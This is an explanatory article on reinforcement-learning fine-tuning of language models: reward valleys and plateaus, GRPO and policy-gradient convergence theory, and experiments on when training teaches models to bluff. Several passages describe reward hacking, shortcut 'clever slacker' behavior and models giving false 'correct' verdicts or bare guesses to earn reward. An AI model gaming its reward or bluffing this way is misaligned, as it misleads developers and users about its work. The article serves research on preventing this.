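# Training AI models toward behaviors that pay off only when several changes happen together

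## What does it mean that a behavior pays off only as a whole?

In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, a language model writes responses, a grader scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This works well for finding small improvements, but it has more trouble producing behaviors made of several parts when each part alone lowers the score and only the full set raises it.

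Self-checking, for example, pays off only when a model can both find errors in its drafts and fix them. Suppose a model gets most math problems right. If it starts looking for errors but can't fix them, it drops some correct answers and repairs nothing, so its score falls. If it instead rewrites its drafts without first finding what is wrong, it changes right answers along with wrong ones, and because most drafts were right, it makes more answers wrong than it corrects. A model with both skills scores higher than one that just answers, but a training process that only ever moves to a slightly higher score may never learn both, because either skill alone lowers the score.

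In this example, finding and repairing errors is the intended behavior, meaning what the developers want the trained model to do. Just answering is a shortcut, an easier behavior that earns reward but isn't intended.

Other behaviors that developers want have a similar structure. To be honest about whether a program works, a model has to reach the right verdict, state it even when a convenient claim would also earn reward, and back it with evidence that the grader can check. To refuse consistently, it has to recognize a harmful request however it is worded, decline it, keep declining through follow-up turns, and still answer harmless requests that resemble it. To verify answers, it has to notice that an answer is wrong, locate the error, produce a correct replacement, and leave right answers alone. Whether any of these behaviors earns reward only as a whole depends on the reward and the model,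 and has to be measured.

### How the training works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the prompt and the text so far. The product of these probabilities over the tokens in a response $y$ is the probability of the whole response to a prompt $x$, written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The model is a policy in the sense that it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training.

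The reward is a number that the grader assigns to a rollout. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which intermediate tokens get no reward and a single score comes at the end, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This score doesn't show which sentence of the response helped.

Training tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$. For a single prompt, the direction in which to change the parameters is the policy gradient:

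$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the change in parameters that makes response $y$ more likely. The advantage $A(x,y)$ is the reward of $y$ minus the policy's current average reward on the prompt. So the optimizer makes a response more likely if it beat the average and less likely if it fell short, in proportion to the margin. The formula averages over the policy's own responses, so in practice a response the model never samples has no direct influence on the update, however well it would have scored.

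The algorithm in most of the experiments on this subject is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the yardstick:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two rollouts out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage rises to about +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore amplifies rare successes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias toward questions whose answers vary little in correctness. Some researchers leave out the division, including Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) in *Honesty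 Is a Race*, a study of when training teaches a model to bluff. They calculate that restoring it would shift the payoff at which honest answers start to win.

GRPO's standard form also includes a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model, i.e. the model as it is when the run begins:

$$-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

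Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $\beta$ scales the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two models' distributions agree, and it is largest for behavior that the starting model rarely shows. Raising a response's probability from one in a thousand to nearly one incurs a penalty of about $6.9\beta$. With $\beta=0.01$ that is 0.07 of a reward point, which hardly matters if the new behavior gains a full point but outweighs a gain of 0.05.

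Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. It measures what a model can do at all rather than what it usually does. If each sample succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that succeeds on a prompt 1% of the time has a pass@8 of about 8% and a pass@100 of about 63%. Under GRPO with groups of eight, only about one group in thirteen on that prompt contains a success to learn from.

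### The reward valley and three other obstacles

Suppose the intended behavior has two parts, and write $R$ for the expected reward of the model with none, one or both of them. A reward valley exists when

$$R(\text{first part only})<R(\text{neither}),\quad R(\text{second part only})<R(\text{neither}),\quad R(\text{both})>R(\text{neither}).$$

"Neither" is the shortcut. The valley is the set of behaviors with only some of the changes, which lie between the shortcut and the intended behavior that earns more reward. Training can also miss the intended behavior for reasons unrelated to a valley, and a fix for one obstacle can fail to help with another or make it worse.

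| Obstacle | What partial versions earn | What the complete intended behavior earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward valley | less than the shortcut | more than the shortcut |
| Reward plateau | the same as everything else the model samples, usually zero | more, but the model almost never samples it |
| Tie | no fixed pattern | the same as the shortcut |
| Misspecified reward | no fixed pattern | less than the shortcut |

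A plateau gives no training signal, because if all eight rollouts in a group earn zero, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that the number of wrong rollouts then makes no difference to the update. Only the KL penalty still acts, and it pulls the model toward the starting model. Anything that gets a few successes into the samples helps, such as more rollouts per prompt, easier prompts, or credit for partial progress.

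In a valley, the training signal can be strong but push the model away from the combined behavior. Rollouts that show one part without the other score below the group average, so the optimizer makes that part rarer. Sampling more of these rollouts only gives a more accurate estimate of the wrong direction. A remedy has to change how the model gets from showing neither part to showing both. Developers can first train each part on tasks where it is rewarded by itself, add reward to make up for the lower score of having only one part, or start with a model that already shows the parts together often enough for the combination to be rewarded.

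A tie occurs when the grader cannot distinguish two behaviors. A grader that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation as to a lucky guess with a plausible justification written afterwards. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) calls a model that takes the easier of two equally rewarded routes a "clever slacker", and proves that an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make either of the tied actions strictly better than the other. A small adjustment, such as a bonus for the right format or a penalty for length, can therefore break the tie, provided that the grader can detect the difference it is meant to reward. The KL penalty also breaks ties, but in favor of whichever behavior is closer to the starting model, which may well be the shortcut.

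Xu's result describes the best policy under a given reward, not how fast training reaches it. GRPO is quick in this situation. When every rollout in a group is correct and their rewards differ only by a bonus of 0.01, dividing by the standard deviation scales up that difference so that it affects the update as much as a difference of a whole point would.

When the reward is misspecified, a shortcut earns more than even the complete intended behavior. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as a model improving a proxy reward through shortcuts instead of solving the intended task. A proxy reward is the score that training uses in place of what the developers care about. Better exploration makes the problem worse because the model finds the shortcut sooner. To fix it, the developers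 have to change the reward or the grader that produces it.

Early in a training run, a valley and a misspecified reward can look identical, because in both cases the shortcut gets more reward than anything else the model tries. The complete behavior would get more reward than the shortcut only in the case of a valley, but the run may never sample that behavior.

In an experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. The verdict "correct", which no test can confirm, receives a fixed reward $b$. The verdict "buggy" receives $r$, but only if the model supplies an input on which the function fails. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, its average reward for "buggy" is $pr$, so on a buggy function the false verdict "correct" receives more reward while $pr<b$. But the model can get better at finding counterexamples, and once $pr>b$, the honest verdict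 receives more on average.

A comparison experiment, on a logic task with the same structure, trained some models with the real checker and others with a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random, at the starting model's success rate. Honesty has the same expected reward under both at the start. But under the lottery, greater skill doesn't increase the reward for honesty, so if bluffing has the higher expected reward at the start, it always will. In the matched pairs of runs that began with bluffing ahead, some of the models trained with the real checker ended up honest, and none of those trained with the lottery did. An observer could not have told which obstacle was present from the initial expected rewards alone.

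### Where the picture comes from

The image of peaks and valleys comes from evolutionary biology. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright compared evolution to movement over a landscape. He borrowed the look of a topographical map, according to Dietrich and Skipper's history of the idea. Each location stood for a combination of genes, and height stood for fitness. If natural selection only carries a population uphill, the population can get stuck on a low peak even when there is a higher one nearby. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (2026) describes the map for genes with two variants at each of $L$ sites as a cube in $L$ dimensions with $2^L$ corners, where a single mutation is a move along one edge.

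In biology, sign epistasis means that a mutation is beneficial or harmful depending on which other mutations are present (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*). It is reciprocal when two mutations each have this effect on the other. The case that matters here is when each mutation is harmful alone but the two together are beneficial, which has the same form as the three inequalities above. *Environmental Dependence of Genetic Constraint* gives an example from the mold *Aspergillus niger*, where one mutation leaves the mold short of arginine and another leaves it short of pyrimidine. Each mutation is harmful alone, but they are beneficial in combination.

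When the interaction is weaker, changes made one at a time can bring a gain at every step, but only in some orders. Srivastava and colleagues recount a 2006 experiment on a bacterial gene for antibiotic resistance, in which five mutations together made the gene's enzyme highly effective. A bacterium could acquire the five one at a time in 120 different orders, but resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them.

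The review also reports a proof that reciprocal sign epistasis is necessary but not sufficient for a landscape to have more than one peak. A route through some further mutation may go around the valley, and extra variants at each site can open such routes. A neural network has billions of parameters to vary, so an experiment that switches two parts of a behavior on and off may show a valley that training could go around. This is an argument from analogy, but it is a reason to check what a training run does before calling it trapped.

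The analogy to evolution is limited because a policy spreads its probability over many behaviors at once, whereas in the simplest evolutionary models the whole population shares one genotype until a fitter neighbor replaces it. One group of eight rollouts may contain five plain answers, two failed attempts at checking and one draft that the model checked and repaired correctly. The repaired draft scores above the group average, so the optimizer makes the whole combination more likely in one step, without the model first having to learn only part of it. The width of the valley therefore matters less than how often the starting model already produces the complete behavior.

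Large natural populations are somewhat closer to this. Srivastava and colleagues describe "stochastic tunneling", in which harmful single mutants survive at low numbers long enough for one of them to acquire the second mutation. But a rollout has no descendants. The model samples each one afresh from the same parameters, so no lineage can preserve some of the changes until the rest occur.

It is also not enough for the better behavior to appear in the samples. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified policy in which each response has its own separate parameters. The score that determines a response's probability grows at a rate equal to that probability times the advantage, $\pi(y)A(y)$. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.79. The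 average reward is −0.62, so the top two responses have similar advantages, 1.62 and 1.42, but their scores grow at rates of 0.016 and 0.284. The mediocre response's score grows about seventeen times as fast because the model already gives that response more often, and as it takes over, the best response becomes even rarer.

Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts with a low enough probability. This happens without a valley, since nothing between the two responses earns less than either. In a real network, responses share parameters, so the outcome depends on what they share. If the best response resembles the mediocre one in the features the policy uses, learning the mediocre one need not hinder learning the best one. If their features oppose each other, the policy may never reach the best response.

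## When does the reward gradient point away from the better behavior?

Suppose a model drafts an answer, then checks it for errors with probability $a$ and revises it with probability $b$, whether or not it has checked. The table lists the four possible behaviors, with their probabilities when $a=b=0.1$ and made-up average rewards chosen to form a reward valley.

| Behavior | Average reward | Starting probability | Advantage at the start |
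| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.81 | +0.021 |
| Checking only | 0.55 | 0.09 | −0.029 |
| Revising only | 0.40 | 0.09 | −0.179 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.01 | +0.171 |

The starting model's expected reward is 0.579, a little less than it would earn by doing neither. Whether training leads it to do neither or both depends on how its parameters control the four behaviors.

### One parameter per trait

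Suppose that one parameter sets how often the model checks and another sets how often it revises. The expected reward is then

$$J(a,b)=0.60-0.05a-0.20b+0.40ab.$$

Checking alone costs 0.05 and revising alone costs 0.20. The last term is the gain from combining them, since the two costs by themselves would leave 0.35 and the combination earns 0.75. The slopes are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a}=-0.05+0.40b,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial b}=-0.20+0.40a.$$

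At the start the slopes equal −0.01 and −0.16, so the optimizer makes both checking and revising rarer. As each becomes rarer, the other becomes less worthwhile, so neither slope ever turns positive. Training ends with a model that does neither. Its expected reward has risen by 0.021, whereas doing both would have raised it by 0.171.

This happens even though 1% of the starting model's rollouts both check and revise, and these earn the highest reward. They push the revising parameter up by 0.0017 (their probability times their advantage), but rollouts that revise without checking are nine times as common and push it down by 0.0161.

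A different starting point would help, but more rollouts wouldn't, because these slopes are already exact. Checking increases reward once the model revises more than one time in eight, and revising increases reward once the model checks more than half the time. Above both thresholds, each trait increases the benefit of the other, and training ends at "both". A model that starts with $a=0.6$ and $b=0.1$ also gets there, because checking declines only slightly before revising passes one in eight. A model that starts with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$ doesn't, because revising drops below one in eight long before checking gets near a half.

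### One parameter per behavior

The model can instead have a separate parameter, called a logit, for each of the four behaviors. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With the same starting probabilities and rewards as before, exact gradient ascent now ends at "both".

The reason is that expected reward is linear in the four probabilities:

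$$J=0.60\,\pi_{\text{neither}}+0.55\,\pi_{\text{check}}+0.40\,\pi_{\text{revise}}+0.75\,\pi_{\text{both}}.$$

From any mixture, shifting a little probability from another behavior to "both" raises the expected reward. When each behavior has its own logit, the optimizer can make that shift without having to change the mix of partial behaviors. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that, even in tasks with many decision points, exact gradient ascent on a softmax policy with one parameter per action in each state converges to the best policy. The proof requires that the steps are small enough and that training starts from every state with some probability.

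Training can converge without progressing steadily. As in the analysis by Shang and colleagues, each logit grows in proportion to $\pi(y)A(y)$. At the start, this product is +0.0170 for "neither" and +0.0017 for "both". Both logits rise, but the logit of "neither" rises ten times as fast. Because softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, the probability of "both" falls from the first update.

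The share of "both" keeps falling while the partial behaviors are common enough to hold the average reward well below the 0.60 that "neither" earns. Once the model has almost stopped checking alone and revising alone, the average is close to 0.60 and "neither" has little advantage left. With a learning rate of 0.4, the share of "both" bottoms out near 0.3% after roughly 2,400 updates and reaches one half by roughly update 7,500.

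The slow part of the recovery is easiest to calculate when only "neither" and "both" remain. Write $p$ for the share of "both" and measure time $t$ as the learning rate times the number of updates. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=0.30\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

While $p$ is small, it grows at a rate of about $0.30p^2$. One factor of $p$ comes from the gradient, which weights each behavior by its probability. The other comes from the softmax, where a given rise in a logit raises a small probability roughly in proportion to its size. The time to grow well beyond a small starting share $p_0$ is therefore about $1/(0.30p_0)$. At the same learning rate, a model that starts with 1% "both" and 99% "neither" needs about 900 updates to reach one half, while one that starts with 0.1% "both" needs about 8,400. The partial behaviors in the original example therefore make training about eight times slower, even though they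 eventually vanish.

Shang and colleagues put bounds on this kind of delay. When a mediocre response gains probability first, the time to reach the best response grows at least as fast as $p_0^{-14/13}$. If the reward for the mediocre response is low from the start, the time grows no faster than $p_0^{-1}$. The difference is small at ordinary probabilities. Ignoring constants, it is a factor of about three when $p_0$ is one in a million. But the first figure is a lower bound, so real delays can be longer.

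Natural policy gradient avoids the dip when each behavior has its own logit. It corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities, which in this case means dropping the factor $\pi(y)$ and changing each logit in proportion to the advantage. "Both" has the largest advantage, so its share grows from the first update. With one parameter per trait, however, the parameters themselves create the valley. The correction can speed up slow learning, but here it only rescales the two slopes. Both stay negative, so the model still ends up doing neither.

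### Why exact gradients can still take exponentially long

A convergence theorem with no time limit is a weak assurance. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, supplied a rate for the case of a single decision. If $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point during training, then after $t$ updates the expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most

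$$\frac{1}{c^2\,t}.$$

In the example $c$ is about 0.003. The formula guarantees that the model will close half of the gap between 0.60 and 0.75 within about 1.5 million updates, but it actually takes about 7,500. Although this guarantee is very loose, any such guarantee must depend to some extent on the best action's probability. Mei and colleagues show this with three actions that have rewards of 5, 4 and 4, where the best one has a tiny probability $2\epsilon$. The policy's expected reward is then more than half a point below the maximum, yet the length of the gradient is at most $3\epsilon$. A small gradient can therefore mean either that the policy is nearly optimal or that it almost never takes the best action.

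Small differences in the starting model can also have a large effect on training. Mei and colleagues compare two policies for choosing among three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Both start by taking the worst action 94% of the time. The policy that takes the best action 5% of the time and the second-best 1% converges quickly. When those two percentages are swapped, probability first shifts toward the second-best action. Mei and colleagues also prove that the best action's probability eventually only rises, whatever the starting policy, and that it rises from the first update if all actions start out equally likely. Starting with equal probabilities isn't practical for a language model, because its actions are all possible responses and a uniform policy would write gibberish.

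With several decisions in a row, the delays can compound. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a task where this happens, using a chain of states with at most three actions in each. In most of these states, the model can stop and collect about half a point, or go on and collect nothing for now. Going on earns nearly a full point, but only if the model also makes the right choice in the states that follow. The third action gives about the same reward as stopping and has a small chance of moving the model further along.

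At the start the policy chooses at random, so it usually wastes the opportunity that going on creates. Stopping is better until the model has learned what to do later in the chain, and in the meantime the optimizer makes going on rarer. Suppose that the model needs $T$ updates to learn a later state. Li and colleagues show that in the state two places before it, the probability of going on has by then dropped so far that recovery takes on the order of $T^{1.5}$ updates. Leaving out constants, a first delay of 1,000 updates leads to delays of about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. Over the whole chain the number of updates is at least

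$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, $\gamma$ is the factor by which each step of delay discounts a reward, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter, and it sits in the exponent of an exponent.

Exact gradients don't help, because the problem doesn't come from sampling error. Under the current policy, continuing really is worth less than stopping until the later choices improve. Once they do, the gradient toward continuing is small because it is multiplied by the probability of continuing, which is tiny by then. The starting conditions aren't the cause either, since Li and colleagues start training from every state equally often and with all actions equally likely.

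*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* describes a simpler chain that produces a reward plateau rather than a valley. Each state has four actions, and the model must repeatedly choose the right one to reach a reward. If the probability of the right action is below one quarter in every state, the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$ for a chain of about $H$ steps. For $H=40$, this bound is about 0.00002. Many of the higher derivatives are just as small, so using the curvature of the reward as well as its slope doesn't help the model reach the reward.

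Both chains were built as worst cases, and they give every state its own parameters, which no language model does. They show that policy gradient isn't guaranteed to find the better behavior in a reasonable time, but not how long a particular fine-tuning run will take. Still, Li and colleagues' task is structured like long tasks in which a careful first step pays off only if the model also handles everything after it correctly.

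In theory, one remedy is to keep probabilities from getting too small. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* adds a term that heavily penalizes the policy as any action's probability approaches zero, and proves that the time needed then grows only polynomially. Mei and colleagues prove that training converges quickly with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely, but the resulting policy differs slightly from the one that maximizes reward alone.

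The KL penalty in GRPO has a similar effect, but it pulls toward the starting model instead of toward an even spread. It limits the dip in the example by pushing the probability of "both" back up when it falls below 1%. It also changes the policy that training ends at. With one logit per behavior, the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ gives each behavior a share proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its average reward. "Both" is more common than "neither" under this policy only if $\beta$ is below about 0.034. At $\beta=0.05$, the best policy shows both traits 19% of the time.

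### What sampling adds

Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of rollouts. The pass@k formula, with $k=16$, also gives the chance that a rare behavior appears at least once in a group of 16 rollouts.

| Probability of the behavior | Chance that 16 rollouts contain it | Average number of groups per appearance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 14.9% | 7 |
| 0.3% | 4.7% | 21 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63 |

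The middle row is the low point of the example with one logit per behavior. At that point, 20 out of 21 groups contain no rollout with both traits. The updates from those groups usually favor "neither" over the partial behaviors, which makes "both" rarer still. "Both" becomes more common only if the updates from the remaining groups outweigh this effect.

A grader that only marks answers right or wrong adds more noise. If a reward of 0.75 means that three answers in four are correct, then one in four rollouts with both traits gets a zero, and the optimizer makes it less likely. The updates go in the right direction on average, but a behavior that appears once in 63 groups provides few samples for the noise to average out.

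*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) proves that policy gradient with noisy, sampled rewards still converges to the best action with probability one, under conditions that hold when each action has its own logit. With a small enough learning rate, the expected shortfall in reward also shrinks in proportion to one over the number of updates. These guarantees apply to the long run, and a training run may be too short to benefit from them. If a run visits a prompt ten times with 16 rollouts each, it has about a 15% chance of ever sampling a behavior that has a 0.1% probability on that prompt.

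A batch with many prompts is more likely to include a rare behavior. With 128 prompts and 16 rollouts for each, a behavior that occurs in 0.1% of rollouts will appear in about two of the 2,048. The model can apply what it learns from those two to the other 126 or so prompts only if the prompts share parameters, and this sharing is also what creates the valley in the two-trait example.

There is a further obstacle that more rollouts can't remove. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the expected gradient for a prompt is small whenever the rewards of the model's responses to it hardly vary:

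$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}.$$

Here $V(x)$ is the expected reward on prompt $x$, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses, $L$ is the response length, and $\gamma$ (unrelated to the discount factor above) measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. The bound doesn't depend on the expected reward, so the gradient is as small when every response is equally wrong as when every response is right.

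Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks, using the older models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of its seven datasets, many prompts had low, nearly constant rewards. Reinforcement learning raised the reward on those prompts much less than on others. A higher learning rate, more random sampling and an entropy bonus were not enough to fix this. Adaptive optimizers don't fix it either, because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch, and prompts with varied rewards still dominate that gradient. Brief supervised training on example answers helped. On some datasets, examples for 1% of the prompts were enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached with examples for all of them.

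Their result applies to proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO modifies. According to Razin and colleagues, the gradient at the start of each PPO iteration is the same as the ordinary policy gradient. So we can't count on a PPO run on a language model to converge as fast as theory predicts for natural policy gradient. Li and colleagues suggest that PPO succeeds in practice because it builds on natural policy gradient, which converges well. GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps only if the rewards within a group differ at least slightly.

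The theorem by Razin and colleagues explains plateaus better than valleys. In the two-trait example with a right-or-wrong grader, the reward's standard deviation starts at about 0.49, nearly the maximum possible. This variation provides plenty of signal, but with one parameter per trait, the signal favors doing neither. A developer who checks only whether rewards vary would miss this problem.

The variation can also disappear during training. Shang and colleagues point out that in their setting, the reward that leads to a long delay has the higher variance at the start. The variance collapses later, as the policy concentrates on the mediocre response. The same happens in the two-trait example with one logit per behavior. If the grader gave every rollout the average reward of its behavior, the standard deviation of the reward would fall from 0.060 at the start to about 0.014 when "both" is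 at its rarest.

### How much do the behaviors share?

A language model doesn't have one parameter per trait or one per response. Lin and colleagues analyze a family of policies that includes both extremes. Each action has a list of numbers called features. The policy learns one weight per feature, and an action's logit is the weighted sum of its features. In the version with one parameter per trait, the features are (0, 0) for "neither", (1, 0) for "checking only", (0, 1) for "revising only" and (1, 1) for "both".

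The first condition for guaranteed success is that some choice of weights ranks the actions in the same order as their rewards. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the logits are $0$ for neither, $w_1$ for checking alone, $w_2$ for revising alone and $w_1+w_2$ for both. Checking alone and revising alone each earn less than doing neither, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ must both be negative. But doing both earns more than doing neither, so $w_1+w_2$ must be positive, which is impossible if both weights are negative. The same contradiction arises for any rewards that form a valley between two traits.

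Lin and colleagues illustrate the consequence with four actions that earn 9, 8, 7 and 6, each described by two features. With one choice of features, exact gradient ascent reaches the action worth 9 from every starting point. With different features but the same rewards, it can stop at the action worth 8, because every way out leads through a region where the policy earns 7 or 6. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) notes that with more actions, shared features can create exponentially many such traps in the worst case.

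Passing the ranking test doesn't guarantee that training reaches the best action. In another of Lin and colleagues' examples, three actions earn 12, 8 and 4, and a weighted sum of their features reproduces these rewards exactly. Training can still get stuck short of the best action, because moving from the worst action toward the second-best also makes the best action less likely relative to the worst. Lin and colleagues therefore add a condition on how the features of different actions line up. An earlier theorem in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* lacked this condition, and the researchers who published it later found a counterexample.

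This can affect a more flexible model, as the two-trait example shows. If we add a third parameter that acts only when checking and revising occur together, and keep the separate parameter for each trait, the model can represent any ranking of the four behaviors. For instance, weights of −1, −2 and 4 put them in the right order. Yet from $a=b=0.1$ training still ends at "neither". The common partial behaviors push the two trait parameters down, and "both" becomes so rare that the third parameter hardly moves. For "both" to gain on "neither" from the first update, the third parameter would have to learn about nine times as fast as the others. Even when a network can express the better behavior, the parameters specific to that behavior have to learn faster than the shared ones decline.

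The rewards alone therefore don't determine whether a valley traps training. With the same four rewards and starting probabilities, training leads to "both" when each behavior has its own logit and to "neither" when the behaviors share trait parameters. Even with separate logits, training can fail similarly if the run ends before the model has sampled the complete behavior often enough to learn it. To predict the outcome for a real model, a developer needs to know how often the complete behavior occurs at the start, and whether training against the partial versions also makes the complete behavior less likely.

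Experiments on language models suggest that sharing between responses is extensive. In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on a single math problem, with one rollout per update and the 0-or-1 reward as the only signal. In around 200 updates, the model went from solving the problem about 10% of the time to solving it every time, and its accuracy on a separate set of math problems rose from about 2% to about 40%. If every possible response had its own logit, a success would have taught the model little beyond repeating that exact text.

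The experiment's starting rate of 10% is far above the range where the theory predicts long delays, and nothing in the experiment created a valley, so it tests the benefit of sharing more than the danger. But when the model's one training problem was very hard, with a starting success rate below 5%, its accuracy on the test problems could drop drastically. Replacing the raw reward with a GRPO-style advantage reduced that risk.

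## When does training teach a model to bluff?

Bottman and Oblomkov trained small language models in a setting where they could measure, before training, how often an honest answer earns its reward and how far an update on one kind of prompt carries over to another. In their code task, the model always earns $b$ for answering "correct", which isn't checked, and earns $r$ for answering "buggy" only if it gives a working counterexample. When the program is buggy, answering "correct" is a bluff, and answering "buggy" with a proposed counterexample is an attempt, which succeeds with probability $p$.

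### The comparison inside one group

Take a group of $n$ rollouts on the same buggy program, of which $k$ are bluffs and the rest are attempts. A bluff earns $b$ and an attempt earns $pr$ on average, so the group's expected average is $\frac{k}{n}b+\frac{n-k}{n}pr$. Subtracting this from each type's own reward gives the expected advantages:

$$A_{\text{bluff}}=\frac{n-k}{n}(b-pr),\qquad A_{\text{attempt}}=\frac{k}{n}(pr-b).$$

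The mix of bluffs and attempts affects the size of the advantages but not their sign. In any group that contains both, the optimizer favors the attempt if $pr>b$ and the bluff if $pr<b$.

For example, suppose $b=0.30$, $r=0.388$ and $p=0.735$, and two rollouts in a group of eight are bluffs. An attempt earns 0.285 on average, and the group's expected average is 0.289. A successful attempt beats that by 0.099, so the optimizer reinforces it. A failed attempt falls short by 0.289. Successes are almost three times as common as failures, but that isn't quite enough to offset the failures, so attempts become slightly rarer.

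The payoff ratio is $pr/b$, with $p$ measured on the starting model. If $p$ never changed and buggy programs were the only prompts, training would preserve honesty whenever this ratio was above 1.

Two papers give closely related rules. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) proves that when two rewards are the same size, GRPO trains the model toward whichever one it can get more reliably, even if the model starts out favoring the other. In the paper's experiments, some models given equal credit for being right and for being brief shortened their solutions to bare guesses. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) shows that a grader that makes mistakes still teaches the right behavior, only more slowly, as long as it is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. If it is more likely to accept a wrong answer, training makes the model worse. The payoff ratio extends this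 rule to rewards of different sizes.

Bottman and Oblomkov left out GRPO's division of advantages by the standard deviation, and the comparison does the same. With the division, groups where every attempt succeeds would count for much more, even when $r-b$, the margin by which attempts beat the bluff, is small. For one of their starting models, they calculate that the division would lower the threshold payoff ratio from about 1 to about 0.77, the point where $r$ equals $b$. They didn't test this by training a model with the division.

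### Where the threshold fell

Most of the runs used a logic task as a stand-in for code. Each problem has facts, rules for deriving new facts, and a goal. For example, if the facts are A and B, and the rules derive C from A and B, and D from C, then the goal D is derivable. If the last rule requires F instead of C, D isn't derivable. The model can prove "derivable" with a chain of rule applications, and "underivable" with a list of every fact that can be derived. A program checks both kinds of proof exactly.

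The reward is 1 for "derivable" with a valid proof, $r$ for "underivable" with a valid list, and 0 for "underivable" with an invalid one. Bottman and Oblomkov gave $b=0.6$ for "derivable" without a valid proof, so that this verdict would stand in for the uncheckable "correct". When they set $b$ to 0, models stayed at least 90% honest throughout.

Honesty here means the share of underivable problems, or of buggy programs, on which the model's most likely answer gives the true verdict. A run survives if its honesty ends at 60% or more and collapses if it ends at 20% or less.

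The experiment covered seven conditions. Four used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic problems with proofs two or three levels deep, with or without a preliminary training phase that rewarded only valid certificates. This phase, which Bottman and Oblomkov call sharpening, raises $p$. Two conditions used code models, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coder and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-mini. The last used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math, where answering "I don't know" earns a guaranteed reward. The table gives the nearest payoff ratio on each side of the threshold at which all runs had the same outcome.

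| Starting model | $p$ | Every run collapsed at | Every run survived at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 (2 seeds) | 0.95 (4 seeds) |
| Logic, two levels, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 (1 seed) | 1.10 (1 seed) |
| Logic, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 (1 seed) | 1.07 (2 seeds) |
| Logic, three levels, sharpened | 0.77 | no collapse seen | 1.07 (3 seeds) |
| Code, Qwen coder | 0.735 | 0.95 (1 seed) | 2.00 (1 seed) |
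| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 (1 seed) | 2.00 (1 seed) |
| Math, "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 (2 seeds) | 0.94 (1 seed) |

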